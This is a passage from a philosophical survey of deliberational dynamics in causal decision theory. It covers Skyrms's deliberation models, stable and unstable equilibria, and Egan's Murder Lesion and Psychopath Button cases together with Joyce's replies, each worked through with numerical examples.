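where m is the number of options. Skyrms meant this for players predicting one another, but the man in Damascus can use it on himself. He starts at 1/2, finds that Damascus looks better, and drops to 1/3. Then Aleppo looks better and he goes back to 1/2, then down to 2/5, up to 1/2, and down to 3/7. He still changes his mind about which city is better, but each round counts for less than the one before, and his credence closes in on 0.4375.

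Without damping, a process can behave more erratically than a regular oscillation. Wagner, in *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium*, studies very simple games, in which each player has two strategies and there is only one equilibrium. Even in these games, a family of learning rules based on imitation fails to reach the equilibrium, and the behaviour can be chaotic. Those rules describe learners of limited rationality, not ideal deliberators, but they show that having only one equilibrium doesn't guarantee that players will reach it.

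Under the Bayesian rule, the man's forecast approaches 0.4375 but never reaches it, so in practice he needs a rule for when to stop. In the computer simulations in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, Pacuit (2015) ends deliberation once every option's covetability falls below a small threshold, such as 0.01. A person who stops at that point still finds one option very slightly better.

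### When leaning towards an option makes it look better

In Damascus, the more the man expects to do something, the worse it looks. The opposite can happen too. Suppose a predictor offers an agent one of two closed boxes. If it predicted that the agent would take box A, it put 100 in A and left B empty. If it predicted B, it put 60 in B and left A empty. The predictor is right with probability 0.9 either way. Let p now be the agent's credence that it will take A. Its credence that the predictor expected A is 0.1 + 0.8p, and so

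U(A) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 10 + 80p,

U(B) = 60 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 54 − 48p.

The two boxes look equally good when p, the agent's forecast that it will take box A, is 44/128, or about 0.344. Above this, A looks better, so the agent becomes more confident that it will take A, which makes A look better still. If the agent starts at 0.5 and follows the Bayesian rule, its forecast rises to 0.63, 0.81 and 0.95, then towards certainty. If it starts at 0.3, its forecast falls to 0.27, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08, and it ends up taking B.

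Here the first forecast determines where deliberation ends, and it can end badly. An agent who is sure she will take A values A at 90, while an agent who is sure she will take B values B at only 54. An agent who starts with credence 0.3 in taking A would have been better off starting at 0.4, but deliberation will not move her there, because in each round B is the better choice by her current credences. Supposing that she has decided on B also gives her no reason to reconsider, since both options are ratifiable.

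There is an equilibrium at 0.344 as well, but it is *unstable*. An agent who sits exactly there has no reason to move, but the smallest push in either direction sends it off to one end. The equilibrium in Damascus is *stable*, since a small push in either direction makes the other city look better and the man comes back. (This has nothing to do with decision instability, which is exactly what the Damascus case has. It is a pity that the literature uses the same word for both.)

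Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) gives the purest example of each of the two patterns. His Nice Demon predicts perfectly and attaches a reward to the act it predicts, worth 1 for one act and 2 for the other. His Mean Demon attaches a loss instead, of 50 for one act and 100 for the other. An agent facing the Mean Demon finds the two acts equally bad when she is two thirds confident of taking the one with the smaller loss.

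### When is there an equilibrium, and how many are there?

Skyrms proved that an equilibrium exists whenever the agent's rule seeks the good and its credences about the states respond continuously to its deliberation. Any other rule that seeks the good has the same equilibrium if it is combined with the same credences about the states.

With two options, A and B, there is always at least one equilibrium. Let p be the agent's probability of choosing A, and let d be the amount by which A then looks better than B. In Damascus, with A as fleeing, d = 7 − 16p. With the two boxes, d = 128p − 44. If d is zero or less at p = 0, an agent certain of taking B has no reason to shift toward A, so certainty of B is an equilibrium. If d is zero or more at p = 1, certainty of A is an equilibrium for the same reason. Otherwise d is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so it is zero at some p in between,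 and that p is an equilibrium.

The same reasoning gives the number. In Damascus d goes from 7 down to −9, so the only equilibrium is in the middle. In the case of the boxes d goes from −44 up to 84, so there are three, one at each end and one in between. In Newcomb's problem d never changes sign, because taking both boxes is always better by a thousand dollars, and the only equilibrium is certainty of taking both. (Skyrms also ran the model with evidential expected utility, where this is no longer so simple.)

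The proof needs continuity. Suppose the man believes that the book lists Aleppo if his credence p that he will flee is at least 0.5, and Damascus otherwise. Aleppo is then better by 10 to 1 when p is below 0.5, and Damascus is better by 11 to 0 when p is 0.5 or higher, so he cannot settle on any credence. But this example requires Death to respond to the difference between 0.4999 and 0.5, and a prophet who makes any mistakes near the boundary would smooth out the jump.

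Skyrms shows that an agent can work out in advance where its deliberation will lead only if it is already certain that it will take a ratifiable option. Suppose the agent is about to learn something, perhaps only by thinking. It is certain that it will then take the option with the highest expected utility, and it knows which option that would be for everything it might learn, including how it would break a tie. If it might end up taking A, then A is the best option given each finding that would lead it to A. A is therefore also best given that one of those findings turns up, which is the same as supposing that the agent takes A, so A is ratifiable.

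In Newcomb's problem, this means that the agent has to start by forecasting, with probability 1, that it will take both boxes. With the Mean Demon, no option is ratifiable, so the agent can't have a first forecast. The man in Damascus can't have one either. He can be confident that he will choose well by his own standards once he has finished thinking, but he can't also know beforehand what he would choose in every case. At 0.4375, he doesn't know how he will break the tie.

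### How much the decision problem leaves open

So far the rule has affected how quickly an agent settles and whether it swings on the way. With three or more options, it can also affect where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent must choose between three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is never wrong fills them. If the predictor expects A, it puts something worth 1 in A. If it expects B, it puts something worth 2 in B. Otherwise it leaves all three empty. If the agent's first forecast is 0.5 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.26 for C, then U(A) = 0.5, U(B) = 0.48 and U(C) = 0. The status quo is about 0.37, so both A and B beat it.

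| | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| After one round of the Bayesian rule | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |
| After one round of the Nash map (k = 1) | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Under the Bayesian rule, A is still ahead of B, at 0.68 to 0.63, and the agent eventually settles on A. Under the Nash map, B is now worth 0.57 and A 0.51, and the agent settles on B. The results differ because the Bayesian rule multiplies the agent's existing credences, which helps the option that starts with more, while the Nash map adds to them, which helps the smaller one relatively more. Both rules seek the good, and we can't tell from the boxes or the agent's values which one it ought to use.

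Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, borrow a term from dynamical systems for a related problem. A process is *structurally unstable* if a slight change to it alters its qualitative behaviour, such as how many equilibria it has. Suppose a predictor puts 100 in each of two boxes if it predicts that the agent will take A, and leaves both empty if it doesn't. The boxes are worth the same whatever the agent forecasts, so every forecast is an equilibrium and the agent stays wherever it starts. If A also contains an extra penny whatever the prediction, every agent who gives A any credence goes to A. If the penny is in B instead, they go to B. By comparison, the Damascus case is robust. Raising the bonus for staying from 1 to 1.1 only moves the equilibrium from 0.4375 to about 0.431.

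Lauro and Huttegger conclude that when deliberation is structurally unstable, the decision situation does not determine some of the deliberation's qualitative features. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden had argued against causal decision theory using decisions that are self-reinforcing (like the choice between 100 and 60) or self-frustrating (like the choice between the two cities). Lauro and Huttegger argue that decision instability and structural instability together undermine that argument. This seems like the right kind of reply to any objection that depends on where a causal decision theorist's deliberation ends. The objector has to show that it ends there because of the decision problem itself, not because of a convenient rule or an exact tie.

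This reply is defensive, though, and some people dislike the whole picture. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow agrees with those who think it is a problem that causal decision theory's advice changes as an agent makes up its mind. But he also shows that any plausible theory whose advice stays fixed has to give up a principle of Leonard Savage's. The principle says roughly that if someone would prefer A however an open question turned out, they should prefer A without knowing the answer.

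### Two people deliberating about each other

Death made his prediction weeks ago, but in a game each player is still thinking about what the other will do. Skyrms extended the model to games by treating each player's acts as the other player's states.

In Pacuit's example, a married couple, Ann and Bob, are each deciding where to go for dinner. Ann prefers Indian food and Bob prefers French, but both would much rather eat together. Each cell of the table lists Ann's utility first.

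| | Bob goes to the Indian restaurant | Bob goes to the French restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the Indian restaurant | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to the French restaurant | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Ann starts out 0.2 confident that she will go to the Indian restaurant, Bob starts out 0.9 confident that he will, and each knows the other's forecast. For Ann, Indian is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and French is worth 0.1. For Bob, Indian is worth 0.2 and French is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If both act on these first forecasts, Ann goes to the Indian restaurant to meet Bob and Bob goes to the French one to meet Ann, so they eat separately.

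If they keep thinking instead, using the Nash map with an index of caution of 50, Ann's credence in Indian rises from 0.2 to about 0.22 and Bob's falls from 0.9 to about 0.88. Each can work out the other's new credence because each knows the other's starting point and rule. Skyrms calls this *updating by emulation*. They repeat this with the new numbers, and eventually both settle on the Indian restaurant. If Bob had started at 0.4, they would both have settled on the French one. For this game and this sort of cautious step, they go to the Indian restaurant if their two credences in going there add up to more than 1, and to the French one if they add up to less.

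They end at a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. The game has another equilibrium, in which Ann's credence in Indian is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Game theorists usually describe this as a pair of *mixed strategies*, in which the players choose at random with those probabilities. In Skyrms's model, the numbers are just the players' beliefs about what they will do, so nobody has to randomise.

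Skyrms proved that, in general and under some strong assumptions, every player is at a deliberational equilibrium if and only if their credences form a Nash equilibrium. The players' starting credences must be *common knowledge*, so that each knows them, each knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Each player must also use a rule that seeks the good and must update by emulation, and both of these facts must be common knowledge too.

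In his paper on ratifiability, Skyrms assumes that the players know less. They share the same initial probabilities and have common knowledge that each will maximise expected utility after receiving some private information (each must also know how she will break ties). Skyrms shows that these assumptions give the correlated equilibrium that Aumann described, in which choices can depend on a signal. To get a Nash equilibrium from it, the players must also already know what they are going to do.

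The model can also explain how people coordinate without talking. Suppose Ann and Bob have no preference between the restaurants and only want to meet. Pacuit reports that from almost any pair of first forecasts, they will converge on the same restaurant. Habit, or a feature that makes one restaurant stand out, can determine which one by affecting their first forecasts.

### Does deliberation pick the right equilibrium?

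When a game has several Nash equilibria, game theorists would like a reason to prefer some over others, and Skyrms hoped that deliberation would provide one. Harper tests this on a game in which one player can comply with her opponent's threat or defy him. If she complies, she gets 0.5 and he gets 1. If she defies him, he can attack, which leaves them both with 0, or back down, which gives her 1 and him 0.5. In one equilibrium she complies because he would attack if she didn't, but the threat isn't credible, since he would do better by backing down. Under the Bayesian rule, if all the credences start at 0.5, the credence that he will back down rises to 0.6, 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87. Her credence that she will defy him then rises too, and they settle on the sensible equilibrium, in which she defies him and he backs down.

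Harper's claim that this happens from any starting point at which the attack isn't already certain is too strong. Suppose she is 0.1 confident of defying him and he is 0.1 confident of backing down. Her credence in defiance drops to 0.02 and then to less than 0.005. He would gain by backing down only if she defied him, so he soon has almost no reason to become more confident of backing down. His credence stalls at about 0.11, and she complies. Under the Nash map, her credence falls slowly enough for his to keep rising, and they reach the sensible equilibrium. Pacuit's lectures record the same difference between the two rules in a similar game.

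Harper's main objection uses a different game. The first player can take a sure 0.6, which also gives the second player 0.6, or she can play L or R. If she plays L or R, the second player chooses l or r without knowing which she played.

| | Second player chooses l | Second player chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays L | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
| First player plays R | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

The second player wants to answer L with l and R with r. If he gets to choose, he can reason that she wouldn't have given up 0.6 to play R, since his best reply to R leaves her with 0.2. So she must have played L, and he should choose l. She can foresee this, so she should play L and get 1.

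If the model starts with every credence equal, L and R are each worth 0.5 to her, so she moves towards the sure 0.6 and divides the rest of her credence evenly between L and R. As long as that division is even, l and r are worth the same to him, and his credence in each stays at one half. She ends up taking the 0.6. This is a Nash equilibrium, but Harper argues that rational players wouldn't choose it. The Nash map and the inductive rule with equal starting credences both lead to this equilibrium.

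The fault might lie with the first forecasts rather than the rules. But then we need to say which first forecasts are reasonable, and Harper thinks this would bring back the older style of game theory, in which players work out what to expect of each other by reasoning about the game. He does find some help in Skyrms's results. Inductive deliberators who start from fully mixed credences can reach only Nash equilibria that give no credence to options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. R belongs to no Nash equilibrium, so we can delete it. Once R is gone, r is never better than l, so we can delete r too, which leaves L and l.

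Harper also objects that the model sometimes keeps players deliberating for no reason. Suppose that in the game with the threat, the first player moves first and her opponent sees what she does. In Skyrms's version of the model for such games, the credence that he will back down reaches 1 in a single round, but her credence that she will defy the threat rises through 0.67, 0.8, 0.89 and 0.94 and still hasn't reached 1 after eight rounds. Skyrms wanted further rounds because they could give an agent new information, but she has nothing left to learn after the first.

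### How realistic are the assumptions?

Ordinary people rarely know each other's exact credences, let alone the rules by which they revise them. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, says there is no satisfactory foundation for the view that equilibrium is what extremely rational players with a great deal of common knowledge would reach. He thinks it makes more sense as the state a community settles into as its members search, without much foresight, for behaviour that works well. Skyrms moved some way in this direction in *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* (1993), where he argued that equilibrium explains behaviour only through the process that leads to it, and that equilibrium is no longer the central idea once we take that process seriously.

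Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, whom Pacuit quotes, doubted that players need to think about each other's thoughts. They held that in a game played once, the only opinion that matters to a player's choice is her opinion about what her opponent will do. Any views she has about what he believes she believes make no further difference. Pacuit accepts that these views matter only because they shape her expectation of what he will do. In Skyrms's model they do shape it, since Ann works out what Bob will do by following his reasoning about her.

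Harper has a more technical worry about how beliefs change in these games. When an agent learns something only about its own acts, the standard principle is *Jeffrey's rule*, named after Richard Jeffrey. The agent keeps its credences in states given acts fixed, and gets its new credences in the states by averaging over its new act credences. Harper checks this against two successive rounds of the game with the threat. Let x be the first player's credence that her opponent will back down given that she defies him, and y the same credence given that she complies. The model's figures require

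0.692 = 0.545x + 0.455y,

0.782 = 0.624x + 0.376y.

In the solution, x is about 1.2, but x is a probability and can't exceed 1. So the players can't be learning about each other in this way. Skyrms answers that we can treat the learning as a black box and still show that it is coherent, but Harper thinks this gives up on a more detailed account.

The man in Damascus doesn't have this trouble. He derives his credence about the book from his forecast of his own choice and a fixed probability of 0.9 that the book is right, as Jeffrey's rule requires. He needs only his first forecast, the utilities, and a rule for revising that forecast in steps small enough that he doesn't keep overshooting. He doesn't need to know how Death reasons or suppose that Death is following his thoughts.

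## Is it a mistake to act on the first forecast?

Two men in Damascus who differ only in what they expect to do will choose different cities if they act at once. This difference seems arbitrary, but it doesn't show that either man makes a mistake. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) described a case in which acting at once looks plainly wrong, and blamed causal decision theory for recommending it. Philosophers have been replying to the paper since it appeared in a journal in 2007.

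### The Murder Lesion

Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. If she shoots and hits him, things will go very well for her. If she misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about attempts on his life. If she doesn't shoot, her life will stay the same. Mary has trained and thinks she would hit him. But she also knows that some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to attempt a murder and tends to spoil their aim. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss. Mary is fairly confident that she won't shoot and that she doesn't have the lesion.

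Joyce puts numbers on the case. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those who lack it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Mary regards herself as a random member of this population, so her first credences are these:

| | Has the lesion | Lacks the lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Refrains | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
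| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

Her first forecast gives shooting a credence of 0.24. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −30, and refraining 0, so

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Shooting ranks above refraining on the causal formula but below it on the evidential formula. Mary's credence that she has the lesion, given that she shoots, is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, so shooting has an evidential value of about −16.7.

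Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot, and he models his argument on one that causal decision theorists had used against evidential decision theory. In their example, a condition causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Susan would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the condition. By the evidential formula, she should not smoke, because smoking is a sign of the condition. Most people find this conclusion silly, and many gave up evidential decision theory because of such cases. Egan argues that those people should give up causal decision theory too, because its advice to Mary is equally bad.

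Egan traces both results to the causal formula's use of one credence in the lesion to value every option, which ignores whatever the option itself would indicate. This gives the right answer for Susan and, in Egan's view, the wrong one for Mary. He writes that the theory has us choose the option with the best expected outcome while "holding fixed our initial views about the likely causal structure of the world."

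Egan also offers the general principle that it is irrational to choose one of two options while confidently expecting it to cause the worse outcome, at least if the possible gain isn't large enough to make up for the odds. But Mary starts out 0.8 confident that she would hit, so she doesn't expect shooting to cause the worse outcome. If she later becomes confident that she would miss, her credence in the lesion will have risen and the causal formula will favour refraining, so the formula never favours shooting while she confidently expects to miss.

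The next table shows how the value of shooting depends on what she expects to do. The probability of the lesion stays at 2/3 given that she shoots and at 1/19 given that she refrains, as in her first credences.

| Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | −4.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −16.7 |

Shooting looks good to Mary only while she thinks she probably won't do it. Egan's objection therefore depends on whether causal decision theory requires her to act on her initial valuation.

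### Valuing an option and acting on the valuation

Joyce thinks Egan wrongly reads into causal decision theory a principle that Joyce calls *Current Opinion Fixes Action*. Under this principle, a rational agent must at any time perform an act that has the highest causal expected utility by the agent's credences at that time. If the theory included this principle, Mary would have to shoot straight away.

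Joyce replaces it with two principles. Under *Current Evaluation*, an agent should always value its options by their causal expected utilities, using its credences at the time. This leaves open when the agent should act on those values. Under *Full Information*, it should do so only if the values rest on beliefs that incorporate all the evidence that is freely available and relevant to what its acts would cause. On this view, Mary is right to value shooting at 2, but she would be wrong to shoot for that reason before taking all such evidence into account.

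Joyce compares her to a blackjack player. The player has seen one of her own cards, a seven, and one of the dealer's, an eight. She hasn't yet looked at her other card, though she loses nothing by looking. She knows she should take another card if her total is 16 or less and stand if it is 17 or more. Without looking, she works out that the chance of having at least 17 is about 0.4, so taking a card has the higher expected payoff. Her arithmetic is correct, but it would be foolish to act on it when she could look at the card first.

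The value Mary puts on shooting is her equivalent of the unseen card. She can easily find out that this value is 2, and if that is evidence about the lesion, Full Information requires her to use it before she decides.

### Why only one state of mind is stable

Joyce needs some conditions to make this precise. The first, α, is that Mary's credence that she has the lesion changes if she learns that she values shooting at anything other than 0. Another, β, is that an agent who learns that one option looks better than the other becomes more confident that it will take the better-looking one, unless it was already certain. Joyce derives β from the idea that an agent who thinks it is free to do what it wants, and who wants to do what looks best, has a reason to expect that it will do what looks best. Mary starts in the odd position of thinking that shooting is her best option but that she probably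 won't shoot.

Condition χ states explicitly that α's requirement holds at every stage of deliberation. At any stage, a value other than 0 still gives Mary some information about the lesion.

Suppose now that she has reached some point in her deliberation and values shooting at x. Full Information allows her to act on this value only if she has already taken it into account, so that learning it again would leave her credence in the lesion where it is. By χ, that can be so only if x is 0. The value of shooting is

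U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × P(lesion),

which is 0 only when her credence in the lesion is 0.25. For shooting to be the better option, that credence would have to be lower, and for refraining to be better, it would have to be higher. So there is no state in which Mary has used all her free information and still prefers one option. Causal decision theory, as Joyce understands it, doesn't require her to shoot, and it doesn't require her to refrain either.

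She doesn't have to change her forecast much to get there. If the probabilities of the lesion given each act stay fixed, her credence in shooting, p, must satisfy

(2/3) × p + (1/19) × (1 − p) = 0.25,

which makes p about 0.32. The Bayesian rule moves her from 0.24 to about 0.25 in the first round, which lowers the value of shooting from 2 to 1.7, and she approaches 0.32 slowly from there.

The 0.32 figure depends on what Mary keeps fixed. In his 2009 talk, Joyce called this method *free updating* and contrasted it with *constrained updating*, which instead fixes the probabilities of the acts given the lesion or its absence. Under constrained updating, Mary remains sure that people with the lesion shoot 80% of the time, that people without it shoot 10% of the time, and that these rates apply to her. Her credence in shooting at the stable point is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. A free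 updater is willing to conclude that she is more likely to shoot than most people, whether she has the lesion or not.

In 2009 Joyce leaned towards the constrained method but admitted he had no principled argument against the other. In a later paper he points out a drawback of the constrained method. An agent who keeps those two percentages fixed can never be less than 10% or more than 80% confident of shooting. If shooting were clearly best whether or not she had the lesion, she would know this and still think there was at least a 20% chance she wouldn't do it. It is hard to see how she could regard that as a free choice. Both methods put the stable credence in the lesion at 0.25, so the disagreement doesn't affect the reply to Egan.

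### Is her own valuation really evidence?

The blackjack player's card is a fact about the world that she doesn't know, but the value Mary puts on shooting follows by simple arithmetic from credences and utilities she already has. Someone who saw all the consequences of her own beliefs would learn nothing from the calculation.

Joyce answers that Mary isn't such a person. She can think about "the value I now put on shooting" without knowing what number that is, just as the player can think about "the card under my hand" without knowing that it is a king. Conditions α and χ have to be read this way because they concern what Mary learns when she finds out which number fits the description.

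Everyone with Mary's information who does the sum correctly gets 2, with or without the lesion, so the number can't be used to tell who has it. In the 2009 version, Joyce even stipulates that Mary belongs to a group of people who all know the statistics.

Finding that shooting looks better has to bear on the lesion through what Mary is likely to do. By β, it makes her more confident that she will shoot. If shooting remains as strong a sign of the lesion as before, she must also become more confident that she has the lesion. For instance, when her forecast of shooting rises from 0.24 to 0.25, her credence in the lesion rises from 0.200 to 0.207. So χ follows from β, and needn't be assumed separately, if the probabilities of the lesion given each act stay fixed.

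Mary might question whether they stay fixed. The statistics describe people who shot or held back for various reasons, and perhaps few of them had calculated expected utilities. If she shoots because of a calculation, her shooting may not be as strong a sign of the lesion as it would be in someone who shot on impulse. Her credence that she has the lesion could then stay at 0.2 even as she became sure that she would shoot.

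Joyce can accept this, because in that case Mary ought to shoot. He imagines a device in the agent's brain that switches into the lesion state one time in five at the moment of choice, whatever the agent has been thinking. Mary's inclinations wouldn't be evidence about the device. She would be like someone with a steady hand and a gun that misfires one time in five, and a four-in-five chance of gaining 10 outweighs a one-in-five chance of losing 30. So Egan faces a dilemma. If Mary's inclination to shoot is evidence about the lesion, she hasn't finished thinking, and if it isn't, there is nothing wrong with telling her to shoot.

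This seems to me the strongest part of Joyce's reply, though the comparison with blackjack overstates it in one respect.

By her present beliefs, the player expects to do better if she looks first, so she has a reason to look. Mary has no such reason. By her first credences, shooting now is worth 2. Thinking until the options look equal and then picking one is also worth 2 if she is bound to end up shooting. If she might refrain, it is worth less, unless her way of picking happens to make her shoot mainly when she lacks the lesion.

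Full Information therefore can't be justified by a promise of better results, as judged by Mary's first credences. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, finds a different basis for it by reading Joyce's case as fundamentally about consistent belief. Mary thinks that shooting is best and believes that she does what is best, yet she is 76% confident that she won't shoot. If she can tell by introspection how she values her options, she has to revise something, whether or not the revision promises better results. Joyce's 2009 talk included a separate principle to this effect, *Belief in Rationality*. Under this principle, an agent should act on its valuations only if they are consistent with high confidence that it will maximise expected utility.

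### Could a perfectly rational agent start there?

An agent who saw every consequence of her beliefs would already know that she valued shooting at 2, so the argument from new evidence wouldn't apply to her. Joyce argues in a footnote that if this agent also takes herself to be free, she can't believe both that shooting is better and that she is more likely to refrain. No perfectly rational free agent could therefore hold Mary's first forecast, so Egan's counterexample fails before deliberation begins.

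The footnote's condition excludes 0.24, but by itself it doesn't single out 0.32. At a credence of 0.4 in shooting, for example, refraining looks better and Mary thinks it more likely, so she meets the condition. Excluding 0.4 as well requires her to be *certain* that she will do what is best, so she can't give any credence to an option that looks worse. She can't be sure of either option, because shooting would be worth −16.7 if she were sure of shooting and 7.9 if she were sure of refraining. That leaves only 0.32, where the options are equally good.

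Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, makes a similar argument about the Psychopath Button, another of Egan's cases. Egan included it because some people don't share his intuition about Mary, while nearly everyone agrees about the button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

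Suppose pressing is the rational choice and Paul knows he is rational. Then he knows he will press, so he can't remain confident that he isn't a psychopath. He could be in the situation Egan describes only if he thought himself irrational, and it isn't clear what ideal rationality requires of someone like that. Schwarz compares him to a person who never makes mistakes in finding prime factors but believes he often does. It is hard to say how confident this person should be in an answer he has just worked out.

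Schwarz concludes that when an agent's beliefs respond to its own deliberation, we can't stipulate just any initial beliefs and then apply causal decision theory to them. This also gives him an answer to an argument by Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* he is discussing. Ahmed adds a second button, B, which also kills all psychopaths. Pressing B isn't a sign of being a psychopath, and although it costs a small fee, it is better than doing nothing. If Paul has to press one of the buttons, the original button, A, is better than B, because it does the same thing without the fee. So it seems that pressing A must be better than doing nothing, and that causal decision theorists have to accept Egan's verdict after all.

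Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on Paul's other options. In his example, A is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and B is worth one point less in each case. If Paul has to choose between A and B, he becomes sure that he will press A and therefore that he is a psychopath, so A is worth −90 and B −91. If he has to choose between A and doing nothing, he settles at a credence of 0.1 in pressing A. He is then 90% confident that he isn't a psychopath, and A is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Ahmed's chain of comparisons works only if Paul's beliefs about himself stay the same when his options change. Those beliefs should change, because how likely he is to choose an option depends on whether a better one is available.

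None of this helps an ordinary person whose first forecast is 0.24. She can hold that forecast because she hasn't yet seen what follows from it. Joyce's argument applies to her if she can work out her own valuation without giving anything up and sees that it is relevant to what she will do.

### Why not suppose the act already done?

If leaning towards shooting is evidence of the lesion, actually shooting is stronger evidence. Mary can foresee what she would believe after deciding to shoot, and agents usually regard their future beliefs as better informed than their present ones, so she seems to have reason to use those beliefs now. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, takes this to be the general argument behind Egan's examples.

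The trouble is that this repair turns causal decision theory into evidential decision theory. Let a be the act of shooting and s the result that Mary hits. The repaired theory values shooting by her credence that she would hit if she shot, given that she does shoot. Write this as P(a → s | a), with the arrow for "if a were done, s would result". By the definition of conditional probability,

P(a → s | a) = P((a → s) and a) / P(a).

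Whenever Mary shoots, the claim that she would hit if she shot is true exactly when she hits. The numerator is therefore P(s and a), and the whole expression equals P(s | a), which is what the evidential formula uses. Gibbard and Harper proved this in 1978. Their version of causal decision theory also assumes that for any act and result, either the result would follow from the act or its absence would. That assumption is hard to believe of a fair coin that nobody has tossed, but Fusco shows that the collapse still happens if acts bring about chances of results instead of definite results.

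This is a problem for Egan, who agrees that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the obvious repair would have him take only one box. He offered no replacement theory. Joyce's position avoids the collapse because Mary values both options using the same credence about the lesion. She bases that credence on her inclinations and never supposes that she has already shot.

### How much weight does the intuition against shooting deserve?

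Joyce agrees with Egan that Mary shouldn't shoot straight away, but he thinks she shouldn't refrain straight away either. Many people feel that refraining is the only sensible choice, but Joyce suspects they are reacting to risk, because refraining keeps things as they are while shooting is a gamble. He tests this by changing the description. Suppose life in the country is good, but Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. If Mary refrains, they die, which has a utility of −10. If she shoots and hits, she prevents the murders, and the utility is 0. If she shoots and misses, the ten people die and the regime becomes harsher, which has a utility of −40. Every utility is 10 lower than before, so the decision is the same, but some people are now less comfortable with refraining.

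Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, develops the idea that risk aversion lies behind some of these intuitions, mainly for a later puzzle in which the agent also has a safe third option. He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's, in which an option is worth its worst outcome plus the possible improvements on it, with the probability of each improvement shrunk to reflect the agent's dislike of risk. If Mary shrinks probabilities by squaring them, then on her first forecast shooting is worth

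−30 + 40 × 0.8² = −4.4,

and she refrains. This gives Egan's verdict without any appeal to what shooting would reveal about her. But it doesn't make her decision stable. If she became sure that she would refrain, shooting would be worth about 5.9, and the two options now balance at a credence in shooting of about 0.13. Solomon takes no position on whether aversion to risk of this kind is rational.

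Other causal decision theorists see no need to correct the theory's verdict. Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues that philosophers have put too much weight on untutored intuitions about Egan's cases. He thinks that anyone who accepts causal reasoning in Newcomb's problem can already justify pressing the button. This may answer Egan, but it doesn't answer Joyce's complaint. Even if shooting is sometimes reasonable, Mary ignores evidence about her aim if she shoots at once, and she could have considered that evidence without losing anything.

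### When acting at once does no harm

The blackjack player has no need to look at her card if its value can't change what she should do. The same is true of Mary's forecast when it has no bearing on the states, as with the device that switches on at random. It is also true when one option is better in every state. Joyce changes the story so that a failed attempt chastens Alfred, who becomes slightly less repressive for a day. A miss is now worth 1, a hit is still worth 10, and refraining is worth 0, so

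U(shoot) = 10 − 9 × P(lesion),

which is positive whatever Mary believes. Her first credences may still be wrong about how good shooting is, but they can't mislead her about whether to shoot.

Neither of these conditions is necessary. Suppose that a miss is worth −4, which makes it worse than refraining, and that shooting is as strong a sign of the lesion as before. Shooting is now worth 10 − 14 × P(lesion). Even if Mary is certain that she will shoot, her credence in the lesion is only two thirds, so shooting is worth about 0.7. The value of shooting falls as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, but it never falls below the value of refraining.

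Acting at once can be harmless even when the forecast affects which option looks better. In the earlier choice between a box that might hold 100 and one that might hold 60, an agent who starts with a 0.5 probability of taking each box values the first at 50 and the second at 30. If she keeps thinking, the value of the first box rises to 90, but she takes it either way. With two options and small enough steps, acting on the first forecast leads to a different choice from longer deliberation only when leaning towards the better-looking option eventually removes its advantage, as it does for Mary and for the man in Damascus. With three or more options, the choices can also differ in other cases, as they did with the three boxes under the Nash map.

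## Must an agent reach equilibrium before it acts, and what may it do there?

For Mary and for the man in Damascus, careful thought ends in a tie. Philosophers who accept this disagree about whether a rational agent must reach the tie before it acts, and about what it may do once it gets there.

### Three verdicts on a man who hasn't finished thinking

Suppose the man in Damascus is 0.2 confident that he will flee. With the utilities used earlier, Aleppo is worth 7.4 to him and Damascus 3.6. If he kept thinking in small steps, his credence in fleeing would rise to 0.4375, where each city is worth 5.5 to him.

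Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that a rational person is always in deliberational equilibrium. He adopted Skyrms's model of deliberation, but he thought an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences and so would not need to move toward equilibrium. Armendt quotes him calling the model merely "a crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. On this view, the man is already less than rational at 0.2, whatever he does next.

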